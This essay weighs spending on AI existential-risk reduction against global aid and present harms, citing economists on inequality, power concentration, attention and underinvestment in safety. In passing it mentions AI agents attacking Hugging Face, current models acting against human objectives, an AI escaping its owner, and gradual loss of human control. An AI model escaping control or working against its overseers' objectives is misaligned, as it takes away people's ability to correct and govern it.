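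| Spending | Amount | Open Philanthropy's $336 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Official aid, 2024 | $210 billion | 0.16% |
| Four companies' planned investment, 2026 | $725 billion | 0.05% |

The four companies will spend $336 million about every four hours. Aid budgets have shrunk since 2024, but for other reasons. Britain, for example, announced in 2025 that it would cut aid to pay for defence.

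Even a small share of world spending could save many lives if it were used differently. At $4,000 a life, $336 million spent on bednets would save about 84,000 people. The tradeoff is most direct inside effective altruism, where the same donors fund global health and AI safety. Growiec reports a complaint from within the movement that nobody can measure what longtermist projects achieve, and one from outside it that donors pass over the global poor in favour of institutes in rich countries. If a donor moves money from bednets to AI safety, poor families lose the full benefit of that money, but they lose nothing if the donor would otherwise have spent it on luxuries. Nobody has measured which is more common.

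Naudé's warning is more convincing as a prediction about much larger budgets. Jones calls spending $100 billion a year easy to justify. That would equal nearly half of all official aid, and a legislature looking for that much money might well take some from programmes whose beneficiaries can't vote.

Spending on AI already diverts far more investment than concern about its risks does. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that this spending is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the American economy, especially housing and manufacturing. Data centres employ very few people for the money they cost, so he expects wages to grow more slowly and perhaps fall. Someone concerned mainly with workers' living standards therefore has more reason to object to data centres than to AI safety research.

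### Fairness to the poor

Growiec answers the charge of unfairness by pointing out that extinction would kill rich and poor alike. He accepts that transfers from the world's rich to its poor do good, and that a preference for equality should count in the decision. But he argues that reducing AI risk is still the better choice if the danger is near and large enough, even for someone who cares about only some of the people now alive. He adds that the money could come from military budgets or luxury consumption instead of aid.

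He doesn't say how large is large enough. The answer also depends on how much of the risk the money removes, and the bednet figures give a rough threshold. Spending $1 million on bednets saves about 250 people, nearly all of them poor. To save as many people now alive, $1 million of safety work must lower the chance of extinction by one in 32 million. For someone who counts only the poorest tenth of humanity, the reduction must be one in 3.2 million. The optimistic estimate that Tarsney mentions, one in 10 million, meets the first threshold but not the second. Greaves and MacAskill's guess of one in 100 million meets neither. On the optimistic estimate, Growiec's reply therefore works for someone who gives the poor some extra weight, but a very strong preference for them can reverse the conclusion.

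Naudé also cites a 1995 growth model by Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon, which implies that existential risk will mainly be a concern of rich countries. Jones's model of growth and extinction gives a similar result, because poorer people accept more risk in return for growth. A global safety policy designed by the rich may therefore be too cautious for the poor, though the danger could still be real.

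Poor people could also benefit greatly if safe AI brought fast growth and better medicine. But Growiec warns that in a free market, the shareholders of the company that built transformative AI would capture all the returns, raising global inequality to unprecedented levels. He wants international taxes on software companies partly for this reason. Without some such measure, poor people would face the same danger from AI as the rich but receive almost none of the benefits.

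### Does talk of extinction use up attention?

Acemoglu's main worries are lost jobs, rising inequality and the erosion of democracy, according to elDiarioAR's September 2026 interview *El debate sobre la amenaza existencial de la IA esconde riesgos*. He doesn't rule out an AI that kills everyone, but he thinks the debate about it hides how far AI still is from superhuman ability, as well as more ordinary dangers that depend on who controls the technology.

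*The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Acemoglu, 2024) suggests how concern with future risk could crowd out present problems. The more people discuss how a superintelligence might behave, the more the public believes that one is about to arrive. Investors then rush in, and technology executives get "another free pass". On this account, warnings of extinction are a kind of advertising. That explanation fits events less well now that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have called for slower development, although rules that only large firms can afford to follow could protect those firms from rivals.

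Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, thinks attention is biased towards present problems at the expense of distant ones. In his Giblin Lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he argues that politicians focus on problems that are immediate, local and visible. He adds that voters gain almost nothing by studying extinction, because one person has so little influence over it.

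*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best available test of whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much impact they would have.

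Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
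| Their impact would be large (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after adjustment for the large number of tests. The fall of 0.42 is very close to significant and is the effect we would expect if Acemoglu were right, but it disappeared in the third and largest study. Participants in that study also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

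Hoes and Gilardi conclude that warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about present harms. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that reading a few headlines once produces no consistent sign of this effect. Months of news coverage might work differently. Participants could also rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas a parliament that spends a week on one bill has a week less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people respond to humanlike AI, likewise treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

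Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers including a vice president at Google Research, focus mainly on the limits of lawmaking in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that laws designed to stop a rogue superintelligence may suit other purposes badly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

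Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk had access to power, but not that their access caused any law about present harms to fail.

Loi and colleagues also argue that future AI risk and present problems can't share an agenda, because a longtermist who counts endless future generations will always rank extinction first. This is a fair criticism of strict longtermism, but it doesn't apply to Jones or to Shulman and Thornley, whose case rests on people now alive.

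### AI that obeys a few owners

In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, Basu takes the attack on Hugging Face as a disturbing sign of what AI agents might do. But he thinks it more realistic that a handful of super-rich people will use powerful AI to establish a global authoritarian state. He proposes a special tax on their wealth, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, he goes further and suggests giving everyone a share of the profits that the world economy generates. A minimum income would leave the gap between rich and poor intact, and he notes that the richest 0.001% already own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity.

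Other prominent economists share the concern. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI could undermine political institutions by concentrating global power. Acemoglu also thinks people are losing control, but to a few companies that use AI for automation and to centralise power.

This danger is hard to class as either a present problem or a future one. A permanent global dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by the longtermists' own definition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden takeover. Governments and companies have had to serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, voting and consumer choice become less effective, and whoever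 profits from the change can use the money to influence politics and culture. If this is right, lost jobs and concentrated wealth are early stages of an existential risk, and work on them also addresses that future risk. Kulveit and colleagues argue how this could happen but don't measure how likely it is.

Technical safety research doesn't solve the problem Basu raises and could make it worse. He fears an AI that does exactly what its owner wants, and better control would make such an AI more useful to a dictator. Acemoglu makes a related point in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He accepts that current models act against human objectives, but asks which humans' objectives people have in mind.

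Safety and competition can also conflict. Growiec points out that governments can watch a handful of laboratories more easily than many. But a rule that keeps the number small also protects the firms whose power Basu and Acemoglu want to reduce. In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, Acemoglu calls for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, which could leave more firms racing to develop AI.

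Basu thinks rivalry offers some safety, because the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. But this is a single case, and nuclear deterrence worked on governments that wanted to survive. It might not restrain an AI system that had escaped its owner.

### Why too little money may go to safety

Leigh explains low spending on safety with ordinary economics. In his account, the risk of extinction rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the capacity to defend against it. For AI, A includes more powerful and more independent models, while D includes alignment research, testing and monitoring. Companies and states keep much of the gain from raising A, as profit or strategic advantage, but the benefits of raising D go largely to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Leigh therefore expects too much innovation that raises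 A and too little that raises D. He wants governments to assess how each new technology affects the risk of extinction as well as output.

Protection from extinction is a global public good, so countries can leave the cost to others, as most do with asteroid defence. Suppose a $5 billion project would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and each life is valued at $10 million. A country of ten million people would value its own protection at $1 billion and would not pay for the project alone. The United States would value its own protection at $34 billion and should pay the full cost even if no other country contributed. Free-riding therefore explains low spending well for small countries but poorly for the United States.

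Leigh's political explanations fit the American case better. Voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster, because they don't see one happen. Officials can also put off a decision because estimates of the danger are uncertain. Governments knew about the threat of new diseases from SARS, Ebola and Zika, yet many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests when Covid arrived.

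Future people have the largest stake in humanity's survival, but they can't vote, buy insurance or sue. Leigh acknowledges that this counts as a market failure only if one gives weight to people who might never exist. The global poor can't vote in rich countries either. Aid and AI safety both depend on voters caring about outsiders, which may be why critics see them as rivals for the same small budget.

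Growiec gives AI companies a further reason to race, which is that the winner may take most of the market and set the goals of the system that shapes the future. He also points to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several groups can take a risky step alone. Suppose five laboratories have each built an unsafe AI, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

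1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

With two laboratories it is 36%. Even without greed or rivalry, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone.

Leigh doesn't estimate how far safety spending falls short. Companies also gain from some safety work, since customers avoid a system that leaks their data or deletes their files. The shortfall should be greatest for work that protects outsiders from rare disasters.

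### Policies that serve both aims

Many measures would help with both present harms and existential risk. An outside auditor can test a model for both biased decisions and hacking ability. Incident reports help researchers study loss of control and help hospitals defend against attacks by criminals using AI. Better security makes powerful models harder to steal, whatever the thief plans to do with them. Richards and colleagues agree that some work serves both aims, such as detecting manipulation by AI and keeping autonomous systems out of the nuclear chain of command.

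New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register from November 2026. The act takes no money from aid and costs little compared with what these companies invest. But it deals with severe harms from a few advanced models, so it will do little for someone unfairly rejected by simple hiring software.

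Making developers liable for damage would also serve both aims, but it works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion in court. If its AI might cause $50 trillion of damage, the company would pay for at most 2% of it, and nobody could sue after extinction. Governments that want to prevent the worst outcomes therefore need some rules that apply before a system causes any harm.

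Other measures force a choice between reducing future risk and helping people now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No leading AI power has adopted such a ban. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI. A long ban would delay any cures and growth that superintelligence might bring, including for people too ill or too poor to wait.

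A ban might also help people today by slowing job losses and freeing some of the investment that Krugman thinks housing and manufacturing are losing to AI. Acemoglu would rather redirect AI than stop it. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reports that he wants governments to encourage tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. This could raise wages whether or not superintelligence arrives, but it wouldn't stop a company from building it.

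A safety budget of $100 billion a year would compete with other public spending. It would be easier to defend if Jones's proposed tax on AI chips paid for it, since the aid budget wouldn't need to be cut.
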